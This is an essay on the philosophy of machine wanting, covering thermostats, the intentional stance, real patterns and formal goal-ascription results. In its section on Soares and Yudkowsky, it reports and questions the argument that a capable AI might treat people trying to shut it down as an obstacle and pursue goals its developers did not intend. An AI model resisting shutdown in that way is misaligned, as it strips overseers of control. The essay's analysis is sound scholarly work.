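# Whether machines can want things: goals, surprise and the observer

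## What it would mean for a machine to want something

To want something is to be in a state that is directed at an outcome and helps explain why one acts to bring it about. Philosophers usually call this state a desire. People ascribe wants to one another and to their pets, and more loosely to plants, microbes, appliances and computer programs. Whether a machine can literally want anything is an open question in the philosophy of mind, and it also interests biologists and computer scientists. Some of the difficulty comes from the machines, but a good deal of it arises because the word "want" covers several different things and because people often apply it to things whose workings they do not know.

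The dispute about whether machines can want things is mostly about wants that would help explain why a machine behaves as it does. In an older sense of the word, "The motor wants a tune-up" means only that the motor lacks something it needs. Hunter argues in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* that all wanting is like this: a thirsty geranium wants water, and a rusting gear wants oil, in the same sense that a hungry person wants food. On that view, many machines already have wants. But Hunter also holds that such a want is neither a mental state nor a disposition to act, and the gear's want of oil never makes the gear do anything.

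### Functions, goals and wants

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but nobody supposes that it wants the blood to move. The function of a part or device is what it is for, because someone designed it or natural selection shaped it to do that job. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses but are not for that, to show that not every useful effect is a function. Philosophers usually allow for malfunction, so a heart too damaged to pump enough blood still has the function of pumping it. Robert Cummins, who treats a function as whatever a part contributes to the capacities of a larger system, accepts that such a heart lacks the function.

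A thermostat has a goal as well as a function. *The Road to Wanting*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one of the simplest kinds. Two thin strips of different metals, welded together, bend as the room warms because one metal expands more than the other. The bend at 70°F trips a switch for the heater, and the bend at 74°F trips one for the air conditioner. The heater runs longer if somebody opens a window in January, and stays off if thirty guests arrive and warm the room. The thermostat's behaviour is directed at keeping the room between 70°F and 74°F, and that outcome is its goal.

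Two signs of a goal are persistence, which is returning to a course towards it after being knocked off, and plasticity, which is reaching it from many starting points. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and get no further, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. The filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only by luck, while Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he must. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues proposed a mechanical reading of this difference. They argued that calling an animal's or a machine's behaviour goal-directed means only that it runs on negative feedback, in which the result of one move corrects the next.

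A system's goal need not match its function. When a heat-seeking missile chases a decoy flare, its goal is the flare, but its function is to hit the aircraft. How goals and functions are related is disputed. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that functions ultimately depend on goals, whereas many people would explain goals in terms of functions.

A hungry person's body has parts with functions, and her behaviour has a goal, but her wanting to eat seems to be something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates this with Nora, who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge to, find the lack of tea unpleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. People can also want something without acting on it. Someone may crave a mango when there are none in the house and not care to go to the shop. Philosophers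 disagree about what a thermostat would have to gain before it had a want as well as a goal.

### How a belief and a desire explain an action

Suppose Nora gets up and walks to the kitchen. The ordinary explanation is that she wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the walk on its own. She would go to the shop instead if she wanted tea but believed the tin was empty, and she would stay in her chair if she believed there was tea but didn't want any.

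A single action is therefore never enough to show what someone wants. Nora might walk to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes it is there, or because she wants a biscuit and believes the biscuits are there. To tell which, an observer has to see what she does when her beliefs change, for instance when someone mentions that the tea is now in the study.

The same reasoning also yields predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of a chess computer that will not take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook and does not want to. Most people who have played against a chess program have reasoned this way, whatever they think is inside it.

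Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that an account like this defines desire by the role it plays with belief in producing action, not by any particular feeling. This matters for machines because it is much easier to see how part of a machine might play that role than how one would establish that a machine feels anything.

The most widely held theory of desire starts from this link with action. In its loose version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. A thermostat meets this condition, but so does a woman with a stutter, who would wrongly count as desiring to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a stricter version, in which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This version still counts some things as desires that aren't. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player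 who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then lead him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault.

The strict version's addition of the word "believes" is important for machines. It means that whether a thermostat wants the room to be warm depends on whether it believes anything about the room. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that it does. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is fine. Searle offered the answer as his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers, but McCarthy meant it seriously.

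Beliefs also differ from desires in that they succeed by being true, while desires succeed by being satisfied. If Nora believes that the tin is full and it is empty, her belief is wrong and she ought to change it. If she wants the tin to be full and it is empty, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can fix the problem by going to the shop. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which the world makes true or false, and desires to imperatives, which changes in the world fulfil.

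The comparison is easier to grasp than to explain, and there is little agreement on what it literally means. *Pleasure and Desire* rejects it altogether for desires. It holds that a desire represents an option as good or bad for the creature and can be right or wrong about this, much as a belief can. On this view, only the resulting intention has the function of changing the world.

Something like the two directions shows up even in a thermostat. The metal strip should follow the room's temperature, and if it sticks, the strip needs repair. The dial works the other way round, because when the room's temperature differs from the setting, the heater changes the room. This is probably a large part of why people find it so natural to talk about what the device "thinks" the temperature is and what it "wants" the temperature to be, though it does not show that the description is literally true.

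### Seven cases

The same few examples recur in arguments about wanting, and each has some features that make people inclined to say there is a want and others that make them hesitate.

An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. A physicist may casually say that a falling rock "wants" to be lower, but a rock that rolls into a ravine stays there. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks the reader to picture an object that keeps changing course to avoid high ravines until it reaches the bottom of the mountain. Unlike a real rock, that object would behave as if it wanted to be lower.

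A thermostat keeps the temperature steady against disturbances, which makes it tempting to say that it wants something. People hesitate because the device is so simple. It doesn't predict what the heater will do, search among possible actions or learn from the results.

A vending machine has a function but hardly any goal. It takes coins and releases a can. People say that it wants the exact change, and it does respond differently to a good coin and a bad one, but a short table of inputs and outputs captures everything it does. If the can jams on the way down, the machine does not try another way of getting it to the customer.

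A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it tends to drift towards food wherever it starts. It is also alive and will die if it keeps failing to find food. These are reasons to say that it wants food. A reason to doubt it is that a fairly short chain of chemical reactions accounts for the steering.

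The digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket for her young. Some of these wasps will repeat the inspection again and again if someone keeps moving the cricket while they are inside, so what looks like care and foresight may not be.

A chess program finds a way to win against almost any defence, and a human opponent can hardly avoid asking what it is trying to do. But its designers gave it the goal of winning, and it pursues no goals outside the game. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, wanted scientific fame and promotion, but Deep Blue did not share those goals.

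A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps. When one approach fails, it often tries another, and it can describe in fluent English what it is trying to do. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* concludes that talk of beliefs and desires is practically indispensable for evaluating such models by their behaviour. People hesitate to say that an agent wants things partly because its task usually comes from a user. The model also learned to talk about wanting from text by people who do want things, so its reports of what it wants are weaker evidence than the same words from a person.

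McShea and Babcock warn against assuming that wanting begins at a particular point in this series. They argue that familiar sharp divisions, such as the one between systems that can seek and prefer things and systems that cannot, either break down or need revision under a worked-out view of goal-directedness.

### Opacity, unpredictability and surprise

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model produces its output, and people often treat this as if it were directly relevant to whether the model wants anything. To judge whether it is relevant, we need to distinguish three facts about the observer. An observer may not know the mechanism behind a behaviour (opacity), may be unable to predict the behaviour, or may be surprised by it, meaning that she expected something else.

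People understand how a fair coin toss works, but nobody can reliably predict how the coin will land. The result also doesn't surprise anyone, because a person who thinks heads and tails are equally likely doesn't expect one more than the other.

A dog owner who knows nothing about how the dog's brain works can still say with confidence that it will be at the door when the lead comes off its hook. Machines can be predictable in the same way. Dennett observes that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

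A person can be surprised by a machine that is neither opaque nor hard to predict. For example, an electrician installs a thermostat and understands every part of it. She expects it to keep the room warm and is surprised to find the room cold, because she has forgotten that a lamp stands right under the sensor. She knew everything she needed to predict the cold room but didn't connect the facts.

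Predictability also depends on how precise the prediction must be. A chess opponent's exact move is often impossible to foresee, but only a few of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, perhaps half a dozen by Dennett's estimate. A beginner facing a strong program cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win.

We also have to ask who is surprised. Suppose a thermostat's thermometer sticks at 67°F and the heater keeps running. The householder who comes home to a sweltering room is surprised, but the thermostat is not, because nothing in it amounts to an expectation that running the heater will raise the reading. To be surprised, a system would need something like a prediction of its own that could fail.

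### The accounts and what divides them

There are three main accounts of what makes a want real. For Dennett, a want is a pattern in behaviour: a system has wants if one can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Other philosophers hold that a want is a certain kind of inner state, but disagree about whether that state must drive action, drive learning or involve feeling. A third group ties wanting to life, because they think only a thing that has to keep itself in existence has anything at stake. These accounts differ over whether understanding a mechanism removes the want. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we should not always prefer chemical explanations to explanations by thoughts and wants, if the chemical ones rest on wider and deeper principles and allow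 more precision. The accounts also differ over whether behaviour that a machine's makers did not expect is evidence that the machine wants something.

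## Wants as patterns that predict behaviour

On Dennett's account (the pattern view), wants are patterns in behaviour, and a system can have them without being alive or feeling anything. It also does not need a part that corresponds to the want. The view appeals to many people who build machines, because they can test whether treating a system as wanting something predicts what it does. The obvious worry is that, with a little ingenuity, one can treat anything, even a rock, as wanting something.

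### Purpose as feedback

The view owes a lot to the 1943 paper on feedback, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which Wiener wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They proposed to study a thing by what goes into it, what comes out, and how the output depends on the input, and to ignore its internal structure. A cat and a torpedo can then belong to the same class, even though one has muscles and the other has a motor.

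Rosenblueth and his colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not. Somebody designed the clock for a purpose, but its hands never arrive at a final condition.

They then picked out the purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback. A frog striking at a fly does not qualify, because nothing the fly does can alter the strike once it has begun. Some feedback also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse, for example, runs towards where the mouse will be.

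Feedback could also explain how purposeful behaviour goes wrong. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, cannot bring a glass of water to their lips. The hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and his colleagues pointed out that a machine does much the same when its corrections overshoot, and took this as evidence that the same kind of control governed both.

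Their definition has a problem when the goal object doesn't exist. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat's behaviour seems directed at catching a mouse, but there is no mouse with which it could reach any relation.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances, as well as what it is doing now. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff did this in 1950. On his account, behaviour is directed at an outcome if, over some range of circumstances, the system would have acted differently as circumstances varied, and each action would have brought about the same outcome. The cat meets this condition, since it would have pounced to the left if a mouse had come out on the left.

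The philosopher Ernest Nagel later built his account of goal-directed systems around persistence and plasticity, the two signs that distinguish Romeo from the iron filings. But a ball in a bowl has both to some degree, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push and gets there from any point on the side. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the processes keeping a system on course be independent of one another. In his example, the body controls the water in the blood through two such processes. The kidneys remove water when there is too much, and other tissues release it when there is too little. Either process could in principle vary without the other. In the ball's case, how far it has rolled up the side fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two can't vary independently.

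### From goals to beliefs and wants

Feedback, persistence and plasticity give a thermostat a goal, but none of them involves belief, and explaining behaviour by wants requires beliefs too. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to his thermostat and defended the practice in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that saying a machine wants something is legitimate if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone to understand what the machine will do, or to repair or improve it.

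McCarthy thought that by this standard it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but not very useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He expected ascribing beliefs to be most useful for systems whose structure people know only in part. He still thought the thermostat was worth including, and compared it to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to talk about an empty box or a box with one thing in it, but arithmetic would be clumsier if it started at 2.

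Dennett developed a similar idea into a general account of how people predict things. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) explains them using Dennett's example of a chess computer. Someone who takes the physical stance works out from the laws of physics what every part of the computer will do. In principle this never fails, but nobody could do it for a whole game. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the computer works as its designers intended, and uses the program to work out the next move. This is much quicker, but it fails if the computer has a fault.

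The intentional stance is quicker still. The observer assumes that the computer is a rational player and works out what it ought to believe, given the position, and what it ought to want, given the purpose of the game. The observer then predicts that it will make a move that serves those wants, given those beliefs. This prediction can also fail, because a weak program sometimes overlooks a mate in one.

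Strong players reason about programs this way. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes what Kasparov wrote after he beat an early version of Deep Blue in 1996. He said that in the last five games he had tried not to give the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, such as winning material or attacking the king, because without one its play drifted. He thought his biggest advantage might have been that he could work out the computer's priorities and adjust his play, while it could not do the same to him. Kasparov could not have calculated the program's moves, but he knew enough about its goals to steer the games away from them.

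Dennett's claims about the intentional stance became stronger over time. In the 1970s he wrote that calling something an intentional system did not mean that it really had beliefs and desires, only that one could explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them. Later, in *True Believers*, he held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. The same applies to wants, because anyone who takes the stance ascribes beliefs and wants together.

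Dennett thought that a thermostat differs from a person in degree, but that the difference is important. Somebody could connect an ordinary thermostat to a different sensor and switch so that it controlled the water level in a tank. Nothing inside it would have changed, so there is little reason to say that its inner state was ever about temperature in particular. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat eyes that can recognise shivering people, ears so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without changes inside. A person's beliefs and wants fit her surroundings so closely that hardly any other interpretation would work. On this view the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale, and it is a matter of taste whether to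 say that it has beliefs at all.

### When a pattern is real

The intentional stance might be useful without describing anything real, just as sailors can navigate by assuming that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. Dennett answered this objection in *Real Patterns* (1991) with a criterion from the mathematics of randomness. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

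His first example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make vertical stripes. He then adds noise by switching the colour of some dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. A shorter description might state the stripes in a sentence and then list the exceptions. An efficient code for the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, about 420 if 10% are wrong, and about 730 if 25% are wrong. At 50% the exceptions take all 900 bits, so mentioning the stripes saves nothing, and there is no longer a pattern.

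A pattern can therefore be real even if it is imperfect and many predictions based on it fail. This matters for wants, because nobody acts on a want every time.

The same arithmetic applies to chess. Suppose that a typical position has 30 legal moves, including Dennett's half a dozen good ones. Recording a move takes about 4.9 bits if we know nothing about the program playing. If the program wants to win and is skilled enough to always choose one of the six good moves, it takes about 2.6 bits. Over a game of 40 moves, the hypothesis that the program wants to win saves roughly 90 bits, even though it never narrows the choice to a single move.

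Dennett's second example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. Those rules determine everything that happens. Anyone who watches for a while will notice a shape of five cells, called a glider, that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where a glider will be after 400 steps without calculating the steps in between, provided that nothing hits it. With enough gliders and other such shapes, one could in principle build a computer on the grid and have it play chess. The quickest way to predict what its vast number of cells would do next would then be to work out what a good player would do in that position.

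Dennett thinks that someone who could calculate every cell but never noticed the chess would be missing something real. He says the same of his imagined Martian physicists, who can predict what people do without ever thinking of them as having wants.

A thermostat shows how much an observer can miss without the idea of a goal. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes an imaginary scientist who studies a heated house only by collecting statistics. She finds that cold weather has no visible effect on the indoor temperature. The house's gas use varies a great deal over a winter's day, but the indoor temperature doesn't vary with it. In summer the house burns much less gas and is measurably warmer, so she might conclude that burning gas cools houses. Her findings all make sense once she supposes that something in the house is keeping it between 70°F and 74°F.

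Two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and both patterns might predict well enough to be worth using. Dennett accepts that, by this criterion, both would be real. If one observer thinks Nora wants tea, another thinks she wants company in the kitchen, and their predictions are equally good for everything she does and would do, he thinks there is no further fact about which of them is right. Someone who is sure there is such a fact has a reason to look for wants inside the system.

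### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

An influential version of the pattern view appears in arguments about the dangers of AI. In 2023 some people said that language models had turned out not to want very much, and that those who had predicted AI systems with strong goals should change their minds. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, were more or less the same fact.

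Soares says that a system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" when it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. Soares explicitly makes no claim about what is going on inside the system. He borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about how it worked.

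Soares argues for the connection by pointing out that a long task in the real world will meet problems that nobody foresaw. A system that changes its target at every obstacle will rarely reach its original one. So a system that often completes long tasks must be good at noticing what has gone wrong, finding a way round it and returning to its course. People can predict such a system by asking what it is trying to bring about. Soares admits that this seems almost tautological to him. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree, so that a chess program already has some wants of this kind.

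He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained the system to reach. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. Birth control would have shown the aliens that humans wanted other things, such as good meals and friends who admired them, which had tended to lead to descendants. The example also shows a practical limit of the pattern view, since a pattern an observer finds can predict behaviour very well for a long time and still fail when circumstances change.

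Yudkowsky and Soares took up the same idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement, when they say an AI "wants" something, they mean that it will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. It need not have human desires or feelings. One of their examples is Deep Blue, which behaved as though it wanted to win. They are confident that it had no passion for chess at all, because its programmers understood all of its code. They treat whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win as a question of definition, telling the reader "That's between you and your dictionary", a line quoted in the online magazine The Hinternet.

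Their warnings about AI depend on what such systems will do, so they don't need to settle whether the word "want" applies. It is less clear that the systems' observed behaviour supports everything they predict. A chess program will find a way to win against almost any move on the board, but it does nothing if its opponent knocks the board over or pulls out the plug. The pattern in its behaviour covers only obstacles inside the game. Soares suggests that a sufficiently capable system would treat people who tried to shut it down as one more obstacle. This would follow if the system's persistence extended to obstacles of that kind, but success at long tasks doesn't by itself show that it does.

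It can also be hard to tell which system has the want. Suppose a language model can answer "What should I do next to get X?" equally well for any X, and a simple program repeatedly prompts it about building a boat and carries out the answers. The program and model together persist in building a boat, although the model would have helped just as readily to sink one. On the pattern view, the combined system wants the boat, and it is a mistake to attribute that want to the model alone.

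Some computer scientists reject the whole approach. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a computer as a device that follows simple instructions and has no wants. He grants that simple instructions can produce very complex behaviour. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like. But he warns against taking this complexity, or our failure to understand an algorithm, as evidence that it has desires.

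A defender of the pattern view can accept the warning, because on that view the evidence for a want is that people succeed in predicting a system by ascribing the want to it, not that they fail to predict it in some other way. The defender would disagree with Fortnow's further claim that behaviour which looks goal-directed is merely a property of an AI's training. Training explains how the system came to behave this way, much as natural selection explains how cats came to chase mice, but the pattern is still there in both cases.

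### The rock that wants to stay put

One objection to the view that a want is only a pattern that predicts behaviour is that a rock would then seem to want to stay where it is. Treating it as a rational agent with this desire predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. Dennett raised the objection himself, using the lectern at which he was speaking as his example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. He answered that describing it this way gives nobody any power to predict the lectern that they didn't already have.

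McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that the problem goes well beyond rocks. They consider an observer who wants to know whether a system behaves as if it had a goal. The observer knows the system's complete policy, which is how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. She tries to describe the system using what they call a teleo-environment, which combines an imagined environment that the system "believes" it is in with an event that counts as success. The description fits if no other policy would give a higher probability of achieving success at least once in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, since the system might have false beliefs.

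Every system fits at least one description of this kind. For example, in an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does, all policies are equally good, so its behaviour is optimal. One might hope to exclude this trivial case by requiring that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one.

McGregor and colleagues prove that this does not help much. For any deterministic system, meaning one that always responds in the same way to the same series of inputs, the observer can imagine an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success permanently impossible. That behaviour is then uniquely optimal. A vending machine, for example, might "believe" that it could never succeed if it once failed to release a can for a good coin or released one for a bad coin.

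Unlike deterministic behaviour, random behaviour is never uniquely best for any goal. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for always going left and always going right, so it can't do better than both. The behaviours that are uniquely best for some goal are therefore exactly the deterministic ones, and these include many that nobody would want to call goal-directed.

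Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't rule out trivial goals either. McGregor and colleagues show that if a description fits a system now, it will still fit later once the beliefs in it are revised by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. However, the system has to update as though it hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its first move succeeded, in which case only lever A could bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it failed, in which case only lever B would work. If the system can't tell which has happened, it should pull B, because it only needs to succeed once and a second success would add nothing. The guarantee that an updated description will fit can fail for systems with limited memory, but without such limits, trivial goals stay consistent indefinitely.

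McGregor and colleagues call their theorem about deterministic behaviour a no-go theorem "in a sense". It refutes the idea that a system has a goal whenever some goal would make its behaviour optimal, because everything passes that test. It also means an observer can't tell whether something is an agent just by checking whether its behaviour fits a goal, even if she knows everything it would ever do.

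This does not refute Dennett, who never claimed that a description only has to fit the behaviour. He held that the intentional stance must also be worth taking. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework leaves out this crucial part of his idea, since it cannot rank one description above another. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. For example, the observer must know the vending machine's complete table of inputs and outputs before she can write down its "goal", so she learns nothing new from the goal.

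Some real systems also seem to want things, even though ascribing wants to them may not predict anything. Beim Graben describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, which made the spheres assemble into snakes. When the physicists added a plastic bead, a snake took it up as a head and began to swim around, collecting loose spheres and speeding up as it grew. People who watched the videos found it hard not to see a hungry animal. On the pattern view, this impression matters only if describing the snake as hungry predicts more than a simple rule such as "it picks up what it bumps into". One test would be to put a barrier between the snake and some loose spheres and see whether it went round.

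### Looking inside for a consistent interpretation

Another way to rule out arbitrary descriptions is to require them to match what happens inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose this as an alternative to comparing how well different stances predict. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical problem in which an agent has to earn rewards in a world it can't fully see.) They assume that the observer knows the system's internal states and how inputs change them. She may interpret each state as a belief, expressed as a set of probabilities, but the interpretation has to pass two tests. When an input moves the system to a new state, that state must stand for exactly the belief that Bayes's rule would produce from the previous one. The system's actions must also be the best ones given those beliefs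 and the goal she has ascribed to it.

For example, suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and a sensor points to the correct box 80% of the time. A machine has a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one when the sensor points left and goes down by one when it points right. The machine reaches for the left box if the counter is above zero and for the right box if it is below. A left reading is four times as likely if the prize is in the left box, so each one should multiply the odds on that box by four. An observer can therefore consistently interpret a count of 1 as odds of 4 to 1 on the left box, a count of 2 as 16 to 1, and so on. If the counter went back to zero after every third reading, this interpretation would fail, because the machine would be discarding evidence that should still count under Bayes's rule.

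This test constrains what happens inside a system, but it differs from Dennett's because an interpretation can be consistent without being useful for predicting the system. A consistent interpretation can also be false of the world, since Biehl and Virgo deliberately allow a system's model of its environment to be wrong. The test is too strict in some ways, because it requires exact Bayesian reasoning, which people and animals hardly ever manage. It is probably too lenient in others. McGregor and colleagues, who include Virgo, observe that the conditions for a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs are relatively weak, and that such interpretations are not unique when they exist.

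### A robot and a lamp

A better reply to the triviality objection is to compare describing a system as having a goal with simpler descriptions of it. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed asking whether a system's behaviour is more probable if the system is a device, which just maps inputs to outputs, or an agent pursuing some goal. The following example makes a similar comparison, with numbers that are only illustrative.

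A robot can move north, south, east or west on a grid of 21 by 21 squares with a lamp in the middle. An observer puts it ten squares west of the lamp, and it makes ten moves east. She then puts it five squares north of the lamp, and it makes five moves south. When she puts it five squares south of the lamp, it makes five moves north. Of its 20 moves, 10 were east and all 20 were towards the lamp.

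She compares the hypothesis that the robot always tries to go east with the hypothesis that it seeks the lamp. To allow for mistakes, each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.85 to the move it favours and 0.05 to each of the other three. The lamp hypothesis favours all 20 moves, so it gives the whole record a probability of 0.85²⁰, or about 0.039. The east hypothesis favours only 10 of them, so it gives the record a probability of 0.85¹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both hypotheses give the ten moves east the same probability, but the lamp hypothesis gives each of the other ten a probability 0.85/0.05 = 17 times as high. The ratio is therefore 17¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹², in favour of the lamp hypothesis.

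Suppose the observer had only ever put the robot down directly west of the lamp. Every move east would also have been a move towards the lamp, so both hypotheses would have given the record the same probability. "Always east" would then be the better hypothesis because it is simpler. The same reasoning applies to the rock. "It stays where it is" predicts exactly the same behaviour as "it wants to stay where it is", without adding a desire.

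The example also shows what is wrong with a trivial goal like the one we gave the vending machine. For the robot, that goal would be to make exactly the moves it made. This fits the record as well as the lamp goal does, but stating it takes 40 bits, two for the direction the robot took from each of the 20 squares it left. Stating which square the lamp is on takes only about 9. By the standard of *Real Patterns*, the lamp goal is a pattern and the list of moves is little more than a copy of the data. The list also doesn't predict what the robot will do on a square it hasn't visited, or if somebody moves the lamp.

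This reply depends on which hypotheses count as simpler, and that depends partly on the language used to describe them. In an invented language, "always east" could take a whole page and the strangest goals one word. But switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, while a hypothesis that predicts better saves more bits with every new move, so the choice of language matters a lot when the record is short and much less as it grows. McGregor and colleagues' theorem is still a reason for caution, because some goal will always fit deterministic behaviour, and only the preference for simplicity rules it out.

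The comparison also leaves open a simpler explanation. The robot may have two light sensors and a circuit that sends it towards the brighter side, and "it steps towards the brighter side" explains all 20 moves as well as "it seeks the lamp" does. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer would have to put a wall in the way and see whether the robot ever moved away from the light in order to reach it. If the simple rule covered everything the robot did, Bennett would deny that it wanted anything, because he holds that a want must group behaviours that no single mechanistic generalization covers. Many defenders of the pattern view would accept that the robot has a very simple want.

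### Does it matter whether the want is real?

Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about the dictionary has annoyed some readers, who think it avoids the main issue. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, accuses them and other writers on AI of a retreat. It argues that they used to predict that AI systems would develop malign intentions, and now insist that it is irrelevant whether the systems have intentions at all. The essay replies that whether an AI is conscious, and whether it wants anything, "matters predictively", and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if the machines will become conscious.

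Someone who holds the pattern view can agree that it matters for prediction whether an AI has a want, since on this view a want is a pattern that predicts behaviour. But they would deny that some further fact, beyond everything the system does and would do, makes the want real. Two AI systems might have behaved the same way so far, though only one really wants things in this further sense. If they would behave differently in some situation, then their patterns differ, and it is worth finding out what that situation is. Otherwise, the further fact can't help anyone predict what they will do.

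Nobody can observe everything a system would do. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares a driver who has memorised a series of turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, with one who has learned the street map. On an ordinary day they take the same route. When a road is closed, the second driver finds another way and the first is lost. Someone who knew how each had learned the route could have predicted this, but someone who had only watched them drive could not. So even a defender of the pattern view has to treat the inside of a system as evidence about its wants, and sometimes as the best evidence available.

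It is harder to say whether consciousness or feeling is one of the inner facts that make such a difference. The supplement suggests that a rising human chess player who suddenly lost all enjoyment of the game and all desire to be the best would play far worse. Deep Blue had no such enjoyment or desire, but it played very well because its method of finding moves didn't depend on them.

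## Wants as inner states: learning, reward and feeling

A defender of the pattern view can treat the inside of a system as evidence about its wants. Other philosophers hold that a want is itself an inner state, and that behaviour is only evidence of it. Some of them propose that a state counts as a want because of how it came to control behaviour.

### What learning recruits a state to do

The American philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to explain how a belief or a want can affect behaviour because of what it is about. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Similarly, if beliefs and wants are states of the brain, what they are about might make no difference to what the body does.

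Dretske answered in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that what a state is about can explain how it came to have its effects. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets and finds them good to eat, which strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking. The connection would not have formed if the state had been unrelated to red pellets. The state now causes pecking partly because of what it indicates, so Dretske is willing to call it a belief that there is a red pellet ahead.

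Dretske treats wants in a similar way. Pellets reward the bird only when it is hungry, so hunger also comes to help cause the pecking, and it does so because pecking leads to food. On his account, an inner state becomes a want for an outcome when learning makes it a cause of behaviour because that behaviour leads to the outcome.

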